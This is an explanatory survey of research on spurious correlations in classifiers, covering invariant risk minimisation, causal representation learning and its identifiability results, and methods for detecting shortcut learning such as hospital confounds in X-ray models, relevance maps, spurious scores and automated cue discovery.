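One extra assumption is that an ordinary classifier will learn the surface cue. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, mention two correction methods that rely on this assumption and use a first classifier to find training examples that conflict with the cue. The first classifier could also be used to create environments, by putting the examples it gets right in one and those it gets wrong in the other. This should work well on Colored MNIST. If the first classifier sorts by colour, colour agrees with the label for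 every example in one group and none in the other, while the digit agrees with the label for 75 per cent of the examples in each.

The trick backfires if the first classifier has learned the intended feature. In the two-bit example, where the digit predicts the label better than colour does, grouping examples by the errors of a classifier that reads digits makes the digit look completely unstable. Colour then agrees with the label equally often in both groups, so an invariance method would keep colour.

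Even a natural division of the data may not expose the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a study by Dranker and colleagues (2021) on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were text genres. It did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was, but this result is less useful because someone who already knows the bias could also correct for it directly.

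### Results from 2026

Grunenwald and colleagues' own experiments give IRMv1 its best recent support. They used three collections of text (book reviews, news articles and film plots) and gave each a shortcut in three ways:

- the label determined an inserted word,
- a hidden common cause affected both the label and an inserted word, or
- biased sampling made a feature and the label occur together.

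In each of nine tests, the shortcut differed in strength between two training environments and was reversed at test time. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On ordinary held-out data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse because it ignored the shortcut, which still works there.

When the two training environments were identical, IRM did no better than ERM, as the theory predicts. Even a small difference between the environments often helped, and larger differences tended to help more. The film-plot task is anticausal, since the genre shapes the description, but it satisfied IRM's condition because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the genres equally common in every environment.

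They also tested a cue they hadn't inserted: gender, which correlates with profession in a collection of short biographies. They paired professions, such as physician and nurse, and sampled the training environments so that gender matched the stereotype for 99 per cent of the people in one and 80 per cent in the other. In the test data, the stereotype was always wrong. Across ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.35 per cent with ERM to 78.78 per cent with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4 to 47.1 per cent, which is still no better than guessing.

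Dependence on a cue was harder to remove when the cue carried meaning. Film reviews with inserted actors' names usually paired Morgan Freeman with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered it on reviews without inserted names from 75.9 to 71.6 per cent. A weaker penalty slightly improved overall test accuracy but left the classifier more dependent on the names.

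These experiments were favourable to IRM in two ways. The researchers knew the cue and built environments that varied it, so probably little else could be mistaken for a stable feature. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which avoids the flexible representations that Rosenfeld's nonlinear counterexample relies on. Grunenwald and colleagues leave natural environments and fully trained language models to future work.

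In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) still defends invariance as a better guide to truth than probability, but says there is limited evidence that IRM improves on ERM. He gives two reasons. Labels supply only a few bits of information per example, which leaves far too many representations possible, and the constrained objective is so hard to optimize that researchers have had to use approximations such as IRMv1. He also cites the philosopher Federica Russo, who concluded from her work on the social sciences that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

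## Causal representation learning

IRM keeps features whose link with one label is stable, without having to identify those features. Causal representation learning has the larger aim of using raw observations to recover the latent variables that generated them and the causal relations among those variables. For a photograph of a stone, the variables might be the stone's composition, colour and size, and the lighting. A classifier given these as separate numbers could use the composition and ignore the lighting.

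*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) sets out this programme. Most research on causality starts with a list of meaningful variables and works out which cause which. Pixels aren't variables of that kind, so a method for photographs has to find the variables as well as the causal relations between them.

### From latent variables to pixels

The set-up begins with a latent graph, which has one node per latent variable, an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. Each variable depends on its direct causes, $\mathrm{PA}_i$, and on some noise of its own:

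$$Z_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, \varepsilon_i).$$

A mixing function $g$ then turns the $d$ latent variables into an observation:

$$X = g(Z_1, \dots, Z_d).$$

The learner has to work out the graph, the functions $f_i$ and the mixing function $g$ from the observations alone. For the stone, an arrow might run from composition to colour, and $g$ would describe how colour, size and lighting together determine each pixel.

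Most theorems in this field require $g$ to be injective, meaning that different settings of the latent variables never produce the same observation. That is a strong requirement for jade, because if density varied separately from everything visible, no method could recover it from photographs. The examples below assume close-ups in which the stone's texture reveals its composition.

The programme also relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. According to this principle, the process that produces each variable from its causes doesn't influence the other processes and carries no information about them. The 2012 analysis of causal and anticausal prediction used a two-variable version of it. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the general idea with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distribution of altitude $A$ and temperature $T$ can be split up in two ways:

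$$P(A, T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A) = P(T)\,P(A \mid T).$$

The two countries have different proportions of high and low stations, so $P(A)$ differs between them. But high places are cold for the same physical reasons in both, so $P(T \mid A)$ should be nearly the same. If we instead split the distribution into $P(T)$ and $P(A \mid T)$, both factors are likely to differ, because the probable altitude of a station at a given temperature depends on how many high stations the country has.

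Schölkopf and colleagues infer that small changes in the data usually come from changes to only a few mechanisms, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. If someone's finger knocks over an object, many of the pixels may change, although only the mechanism for the finger's position has changed. A method can use this hypothesis to judge representations, because one in which nearly every coordinate changes from one environment to the next is probably not the causal one.

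Variables can be correlated even when independent mechanisms produce them. Altitude and temperature, for example, are strongly correlated. Similarly, *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) mentions that sinks and mirrors tend to appear in the same pictures. A method that looked only for statistically independent variables would have trouble with either pair.

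### Why passive data are not enough

Suppose that a stone's composition is a single number $M$, that the lighting is another number $L$, and that the two are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

$$U = \frac{M + L}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad V = \frac{M - L}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$U$ and $V$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is $(\operatorname{Var} M - \operatorname{Var} L)/2 = 0$. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so $U$ and $V$ have the same joint distribution as $M$ and $L$. A function that undoes the rotation and then applies the mixing function produces the same photographs from $U$ and $V$ as the mixing function produces from $M$ and $L$. A model with $U$ and $V$ as its latent variables therefore fits the photographs just as well, however many there are. But a classifier that used $U$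 as its measure of composition could classify the same stone differently when someone moved the lamp.

Now suppose the photographer varies the lamp more widely, which raises the variance of $L$ to 4 and leaves the stones as they were.

| | Ordinary photographs | Lighting varied more |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $M$ | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of $L$ | 1 | 4 |
| Covariance of $M$ and $L$ | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of $U$ | 1 | 2.5 |
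| Variance of $V$ | 1 | 2.5 |
| Covariance of $U$ and $V$ | 0 | −1.5 |

If $U$ and $V$ were the independent latent variables and the intervention had affected only one of them, the variance of the other would still be 1 and their covariance would still be 0. Instead, both variances rise and the covariance has a magnitude of 1.5, so the rotated model is wrong.

This argument assumes that neither latent variable causes the other. Without that assumption, one intervention isn't enough. Consider a rival model with the latent variables $L$ and $N = M + L$, in which lighting causes $N$:

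$$N = L + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

Varying the lamp doesn't change this equation, so the rival also explains the new photographs by altering one mechanism. Squires and colleagues give a similar numerical example.

A second intervention, on composition, can rule out the rival if we know that the intervention was perfect, meaning that it cut the variable off from all its causes. Suppose the photographer picks a more varied set of stones, so that the variance of $M$ rises to 4. Under the rival, this could be a change in the noise that feeds into $N$, with lighting still influencing $N$. But a perfect intervention on $N$ would have reduced its covariance with $L$ to 0, and in the new photographs it is still 1. What we can infer from the data therefore depends on what we already know about the intervention.

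### The disentanglement impossibility theorem

The rotation example relies on Gaussian variables, whose cloud of points is round. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is more general. A representation is disentangled, roughly, if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its coordinates. Take any two or more independent latent variables whose joint distribution has a density, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that

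- $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and
- $\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$, so every new coordinate depends on every old one.

For every model with latent variables $z$, there is another with latent variables $f(z)$ that generates the same observations. One way to build $f$ is to stretch each variable separately until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching. A method that receives only the observations can't distinguish the two models, so its representation must be entangled with respect to the latent variables of at least one of them.

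The theorem covers models with arbitrary mixing functions, and restricting the mixing can remove the problem. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. Hiding the difference requires the nonlinear stretching, which is ruled out if the mixing is known to be linear. This is why linear independent component analysis, a much older method, can recover independent non-Gaussian variables from passive data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised learning needs built-in assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them openly.

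They also tested whether the assumptions implicit in existing methods were good enough, by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images whose generating factors they knew. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true factors, which wouldn't be available in a real problem. They also found no evidence that a more disentangled representation reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures of disentanglement don't always agree, so part of any reported success may depend on the measure.

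### What interventions make recoverable

Latent variables are identifiable if the data determine them, up to stated ambiguities such as order and scale. Squires and colleagues proved an identifiability result under the following assumptions:

- The relations among the latent variables are linear, and so is the mixing. There are at least as many observed variables as latent ones.
- One environment has no interventions.
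- Every other environment comes from a perfect intervention on a single latent variable.
- Every latent variable is the target of one of these interventions.

The covariances in the different environments then determine the latent graph, the mixing and the target of each intervention. For $d$ latent variables, $d$ interventions are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If the interventions are imperfect, the data still determine which variables are upstream of which, but not every arrow in the graph.

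The method compares precision matrices, which are the inverses of the covariance matrices. Suppose the observations in the jade example are just $U$ and $V$. The precision matrix for ordinary photographs is the identity matrix, and subtracting it from the one for varied lighting gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & 0.375 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = -0.375 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

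This matrix has rank one and depends only on $U - V$, which equals $\sqrt{2}\,L$, so the comparison has recovered lighting up to scale. An intervention on a variable that has latent causes normally gives a difference of rank two. The method therefore starts with the rank-one environments, which identify the variables at the top of the graph. It then removes those directions from the remaining matrices and repeats the process further down the graph.

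Squires and colleagues suggest that their work could be applied to cells exposed to various small molecules. Each molecule would have to disable one mechanism in the cell completely and leave the others unaffected. They don't expect every molecule to be that selective, and propose filtering out the ones that aren't.

Later results relax these assumptions one or two at a time. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough even when latent variables outnumber observed ones, as long as the noise isn't Gaussian. Covariances alone don't suffice in that case, so the method also uses higher-order statistics. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allowed nonlinear mixing, but their theorem still needs linear relations with Gaussian noise among the latent variables, and an intervention on each of them, as Gamella, Bing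 and Runge explain in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, go further. Their environments may change several latent variables at once, the changes may be imperfect, and their targets may be unknown. The mixing can be any sufficiently smooth invertible function. If each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and the environments vary enough, the data determine the whole latent graph.

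The theorem requires many environments. One of its two conditions on variety needs $2n + m + 1$ of them, where $n$ is the number of latent variables and $m$ is the number of pairs that remain dependent given all the others. For five variables whose pairs all remain dependent, that is 21, and the other condition needs more. The recovered variables can also be slightly impure, since each may be mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects everything it affects. If composition affects colour, and colour affects no other latent variable, the recovered composition is clean but the recovered colour may contain some composition.

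Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduced the number of environments needed by returning to linear mixing and linear relations. Their interventions hold several latent variables fixed at once. For every two latent variables, each must be fixed in some environment where the other is not. Ten environments are enough for 252 latent variables, because there are 252 ways to choose 5 environments from 10, and if each variable is fixed in a different set of 5, no set contains another. The number of environments needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables. The lower bound of $d$ doesn't apply here because it holds for interventions on one variable at a time. The method also needs ordinary data under two noise conditions, and the ratio between the two noise variances must be different for each latent variable.

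Lee and colleagues also give error bounds for finite samples, which are rare in this field. Identifiability theorems usually assume that the distribution in each environment is known exactly, so they don't show how many photographs are needed.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) gives a result that needs no interventions. It assumes that each latent variable takes a small number of values, such as a disease that is present or absent, and that each observed variable depends on only some of the latent ones. Under further conditions, a single set of passive observations determines the latent variables up to relabelling, except for a negligible set of parameter values. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which covers continuous variables and does not limit which latent variables affect which observations. The paper's estimation procedure recovers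 the latent graph up to Markov equivalence, so the direction of some arrows may remain undetermined.

### Up to permutation and scaling

A typical identifiability theorem guarantees recovery of the latent variables "up to permutation and scaling". Permutation means that the coordinates come in no particular order and without names. One tracks composition and another lighting, but the unlabelled data don't show which is which. Scaling means that a coordinate has no fixed unit or sign, so the recovered composition could be $M$, $3M$ or $-0.2M$.

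With nonlinear mixing, the ambiguity is usually larger. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe a common standard of success in which each learned coordinate satisfies

$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big),$$

where $Z^*$ are the true latent variables, $\pi$ rearranges them and each $\psi_j$ is an unknown invertible function of one variable. A method that recovers $e^M$ instead of $M$ would meet this standard. It would put three stones with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2 in the right order, but at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the equal steps between them would disappear. A weaker standard requires only that groups of variables be separated from each other. A method could then mix composition with colour inside one group, as long as it kept both apart from lighting.

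Numerical cutoffs are therefore not meaningful by themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that if someone learns a continuous variable and then divides it at a threshold, the threshold's meaning can change with the variable's scale. They argue that discrete latent variables avoid this, because only their labels are ambiguous. But their model assumes that the latent variables are discrete. If composition varied continuously, a two-state model would impose a boundary that wasn't there.

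### Simulations and a tunnel of light

Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Squires and colleagues, for example, generated random models with 5 latent and 10 observed variables, and their method's errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They also fitted a model to gene activity in lung cancer cells and showed that the method could recover that model from data simulated from it, using 1 million to 100 million samples. When they applied the method to the real measurements from 90,000 cells, they could only illustrate how someone might use it, because nobody knows the true latent variables. Zhang and colleagues report that the latent variables they found in educational test data match recognized skills, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a match with known causes.

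Gamella and colleagues instead built a test on a real physical system whose causes they controlled. Their light tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue settings, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. The lamp's three settings and the two polarizer angles are the true latent variables, and the images and sensor readings are the observations. The physics is simple, and an ordinary network trained with the correct answers could predict all five variables from the images. They then tried one method from each of three families, and also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

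The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six environments. On the simulated images, its coordinates had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true settings. On the real images, the average correlation was 0.285, and five runs produced five very different latent graphs. The main difference between the two data sets was noise from the flickering lamp and the camera, which violates the method's assumption that the same latent values always give the same image.

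The second method, which compares different kinds of measurement of the same scene, recovered the lamp's colours but not the angles of the polarizers, even though one of its inputs was a nearly perfect reading of the angle. The third, CITRIS, uses sequences over time and is given the target of each intervention. It failed on both real and simulated data. Its coordinates explained about 9 per cent of the variation in the matching settings on real data and 12 per cent on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues couldn't tell whether these two methods failed because the data violated their assumptions or because training hadn't found a good solution.

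The test covered only three methods on one apparatus, and Gamella and colleagues report that network designs and other details drastically affected some of the results, so better-tuned versions might do better. But the tunnel is much simpler than a street or a hospital ward, so the failures are a bad sign for applications to ordinary photographs. Gamella and colleagues also chose the settings to match each method's assumptions about the latent graph, so the experiment tested only the assumptions about mixing.

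Li and colleagues found on the CausalVerse benchmark that the benefit of a causal constraint depended heavily on the task they trained the network on, such as reconstructing an image or filling in its missing parts. Identifiability theorems provide little guidance on which task to choose.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of methods for finding causal structure, points out that separating causal explanations that produce the same distribution requires assumptions, not more data. In causal representation learning, the assumptions concern unobserved variables, so it is hard to see how anyone could verify, for example, that a drug disabled exactly one hidden mechanism in a cell. A skeptic could say that the theorems only replace one hard problem with another, since someone who can't tell whether a coordinate mixes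 composition with lighting probably can't tell whether an intervention on composition was perfect either.

Some assumptions have testable consequences. In the linear model of Squires and colleagues, an intervention on one latent variable can change the precision matrix only by a matrix of rank one or two. A change of higher rank shows that the intervention had more than one target or that the model is wrong in some other way. They turned this into a statistical test, which worked well in their simulations. But passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because the rival model with $N = M + L$ also gives a change of rank one when the lighting varies.

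Theorists have also tried to weaken the assumptions. Ng and colleagues note that techniques for altering gene activity often reduce a gene's dependence on its usual causes without removing it, and that researchers usually don't know the targets in advance. Their theorem allows for both, but it requires the environments to vary enough. This requirement is expressed in derivatives of the unknown latent distribution and is no easier to check directly than the assumptions it replaces. Gamella and colleagues think the theory is already advanced in many respects, and that applying it reliably is now an equally important challenge.

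Sometimes the assumptions come from knowledge of the experiment, and I find this the most convincing reply. A photographer who moves a lamp knows without a statistical test that the stone's composition stayed the same. The objection is much stronger when the environments are different hospitals or countries, because these may differ in many ways that nobody planned.

One could also hold back one intervention and check whether the fitted model predicts its effects. A failure would count against the model, but a success would be harder to interpret because the model could still be wrong about other interventions. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, derive what else is required for two models that agree on the observed conditions to also agree on new ones.

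### From a recovered variable to a category boundary

If a method recovered composition as a separate coordinate, a rule based on that coordinate would classify a stone the same way under any lamp, an improvement over a classifier trained with ERM.

Adding interventional data to ordinary training may not achieve this. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained a network to predict two binary variables, $A$ and $B$, from points on a plane. In ordinary data $B$ always equalled $A$, and $B$ was easier to read. Of the 40,000 training examples, 400 came from interventions that set $B$ at random. The network predicted $A$ correctly for 99.97 per cent of ordinary examples but only 58.56 per cent of interventional ones, about what it would get by always giving the more common answer. Giving the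 interventional examples as much weight as the ordinary ones raised accuracy on the interventional examples to 68.65 per cent.

Sreekumar and Boddeti did better than ordinary training with a method that enforces independence between the features for $A$ and $B$ in the interventional examples. The method requires knowing that $A$ causes $B$, but it doesn't have to recover every latent variable, so its goal may be more realistic for someone who only wants a reliable classifier.

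Even a perfect representation does not determine which coordinate defines the category. If someone had photographed every jadeite in a labelled collection under a warm lamp and every nephrite under a cold one, a cutoff on the lighting coordinate would fit the labels as well as a cutoff on composition. Distinguishing the two would still require a labelled exception, such as a jadeite photographed under a cold lamp, but a single exception would be more informative than it is with pixels because there are only a few separate coordinates to choose from.

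The position of the cutoff also has to come from outside the method. Jadeite and nephrite have quite different compositions, so any cutoff in the gap between them gives the same answers, but many categories have no such gap. A method might recover the severity of a disease perfectly, up to scale, without giving a reason to start treatment at one level of severity rather than another.

The choice of latent variables can also depend on the investigator's purposes. Schölkopf and colleagues say the right level of detail depends on the tasks of interest and which interventions are possible. A jeweller who can only change the lamp and swap one stone for another might need a single variable for composition, while a geologist who can vary the iron content would need several. Both could be correct about the causes of what they observe, so recovering a latent variable doesn't by itself show that it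 marks out a natural kind.

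## Detecting reliance on surface cues

Most people first check a trained classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, but these can't reveal a shortcut if they come from the same source as the training examples. If two rules disagree on a share $\delta$ of the inputs from a source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most $\delta$. For the colour and density rules, $\delta$ is zero in the jade catalogues without the 50 exceptional stones and only 5 per cent with them. When those stones are included, worst-group accuracy would expose the colour rule, but only if someone already suspected colour. As Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) point out in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, a learned shortcut even inflates the score on held-out examples from the same source, because the cue still helps the classifier.

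Every other method needs something extra: data from elsewhere, access to the model, a suspected cue, or a second program to suggest one.

### Testing at new hospitals

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2 per cent of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2 per cent) or Indiana (1.0 per cent). The researchers trained the same type of convolutional network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on the two combined, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing.

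The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

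Three of the five falls, those to 0.695, 0.717 and 0.815, were statistically significant. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimates there are imprecise.

The 0.931 is suspicious even without the Indiana data, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Pooling them raises the AUC because many of the pairs now contain one X-ray from each hospital, and a network that detects the hospital can rank those pairs well without using the lungs. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

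To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, they assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. Overall prevalence was always 5 per cent, but the rate at each hospital varied. With 5 per cent at both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it scored 0.899 at the same hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the gain at the original hospitals was illusory than that the network became worse at finding pneumonia.

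A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Removing the tokens wouldn't have concealed which hospital an image came from, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent confidence. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only afterwards.

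A new site usually differs from the old one in many ways at once, so a fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cue, or even prove that there is one. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. A classifier can also rely on a shortcut and still score well at a new site if the cue is present there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or air around the lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A classifier that relies on the tube could do well at many hospitals and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

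### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

A more direct approach is to look for the parts of an input that affect the classifier's output. An explanation map shows the result as an image in which each pixel's brightness represents its importance for one decision.

Researchers often name what such maps uncover after Clever Hans, a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) recounts that his answers were consistently correct, but later studies found that he was watching for unintended gestures by his trainer or other people. Giving him more sums with the same people in view would have been like testing a classifier on held-out data from the same source, because the same cues would still have been present.

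Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers that both recognized horses well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides it among the pixels, so that the relevance $R_p$ of all the pixels $p$ adds up to the output:

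$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The relevance was on the horse and rider for the neural network, but mostly in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source. Nobody had noticed that the tag was distinctive to the horse photographs, since few people look through thousands of photographs one by one.

The researchers then checked the maps by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the Fisher vector classifier's decision much weaker but hardly changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

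Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps across a whole class. For horses it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting the maps by eye. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of other photographs, usually with plain blue for aeroplanes. The network used this padding as a cue, and its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the images differently. SpRAy doesn't require a list of suspected cues, but a person still has to examine each group and decide whether it makes sense.

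Reliance on surface cues can have sources other than biased data. Kauffmann and colleagues studied anomaly detectors, which learn what normal items look like and flag the rest. They took each detector's accuracy score and subtracted a score for how well its explanation maps matched the true defects. One detector scored 96.4 out of 100 at spotting defective toothbrushes, but its maps scored only about 20. The researchers attribute the mismatches to the detectors' structure rather than to correlations in the data. However, their measure assumes the maps accurately show which features a detector used, so inaccurate maps would produce the same result as a detector that used the wrong features.

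### Changing only the suspected cue

The Ferrari experiment doesn't depend on the accuracy of any map. Someone changes the suspected cue, leaves everything else as it was, and sees whether the output moves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a number that they call the spurious score. Take inputs that lack the cue and that the classifier $f$ doesn't assign to class $j$, then add the cue:

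$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 200 untagged photographs of cars (the numbers are invented). When we paste the horse tag onto each photograph, it labels 180 of them "horse", so the spurious score is 180/200, or 0.90. Any object in the corner might have confused it, so we also paste a blank patch of the same size in the same place. If this changes 10 labels, the patch scores 0.05, and the remaining 0.85 must be due to what is on the tag.

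Counting changed labels can miss a smaller effect. With only two classes, if the tag always raises the probability of "horse" from 0.05 to 0.45, no label changes and the spurious score is zero, even though that probability has risen by 40 percentage points. The average change in probability is therefore worth measuring too.

Adding and removing a cue can also give different results. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag to remove, so the Fisher vector classifier must have used something else to recognize the ones it got right. Removing tags measures how much the classifier depended on them in the photographs that had them, while adding them to other photographs measures how easily they can mislead it.

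This test isolates one cue and, unlike a test at a new hospital, can use examples the developer already has. But someone has to suspect the cue and be able to change it without changing anything else. An edited image may also be unlike anything in the training data. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* that the output can then change enormously even when the edit removes only unimportant pixels. The blank patch is a partial safeguard because it is about as unnatural as the tag.

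### Checking the maps against known answers

Adebayo and colleagues used the spurious score to test how far people can trust explanations of classifiers. They trained some classifiers on images with an artificial cue in one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They treated classifiers with a spurious score above 0.85 as relying on the cue and those with scores below 0.1 for every cue as normal, so they knew what a correct explanation of each classifier should contain.

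They ran both kinds of classifier on images with the tag and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map in which only the tag mattered. On their measure of visual similarity, values of 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate and values above 0.75 are high. The ranges cover four ways of making the maps.

| Task | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
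| Dog breeds | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when it relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background, which is hard to see, none of the four kinds of map reliably revealed it. Maps of images without the cue also helped little, and a developer may have only these if nobody knows about the cue.

The study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on an artificial cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions, and 3 among people who also saw an explanation but weren't warned about such cues. Adebayo and colleagues don't count a median of 3 as rejecting the classifier. Even among people who were warned, the median fell to 2 with only one kind of explanation,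 which measures how much the classifier responds to concepts the user chose in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more pessimistic reading. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. Both results are compatible with using maps to identify possible cues. The horse tag was visible and easy to describe, and an intervention confirmed that the classifier relied on it. Without an intervention, a bright corner on a map is only weak evidence of such reliance.

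### Discovering cues that nobody has named

Three systems from 2026 try to automate the search for suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for shortcuts in text classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that can check any text, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*".
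2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and repeat the check on separate examples.
3. The program compares how often the classifier wrongly gives that label when the pattern is present with how often it gives the label when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

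The main test was natural language inference. From 625 candidate patterns, the first two steps selected ten, and the last step confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two language models from about 2019. The confirmed patterns included known shortcuts, such as word overlap between the two sentences. Removing this overlap lowered the probability the models gave to "the second follows from the first" by up to 15 percentage points on average.

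BERT turned out to use nine out of ten of the selected patterns, but nobody knows what share of BERT's shortcuts the system found. The pattern with the strongest link to a label was not confirmed as a shortcut for either model, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. They are right in general, but this pattern is a poor example because removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average. It occurred in only 1 per cent of the examples with that label, so there may have been too few texts to confirm the effect.

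To check for false alarms, they ran the system on two collections of film reviews, where it should find no surface cues. The statistical steps selected words such as "bad" and "superb", which express the reviewer's opinion and are not surface cues. The last step rejected every pattern it could test, 5 in one collection and 8 in the other. This is encouraging, but even if the 13 tests were independent, a true false-alarm rate of about 20 per cent could still produce no false alarms.

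The system can also confirm that a classifier uses a pattern without showing that the pattern is spurious. In a classifier of toxic online comments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. The classifier was right to change its output if the rewriting made the comments milder, but it was relying on particular words if the rewritten comments were just as toxic.

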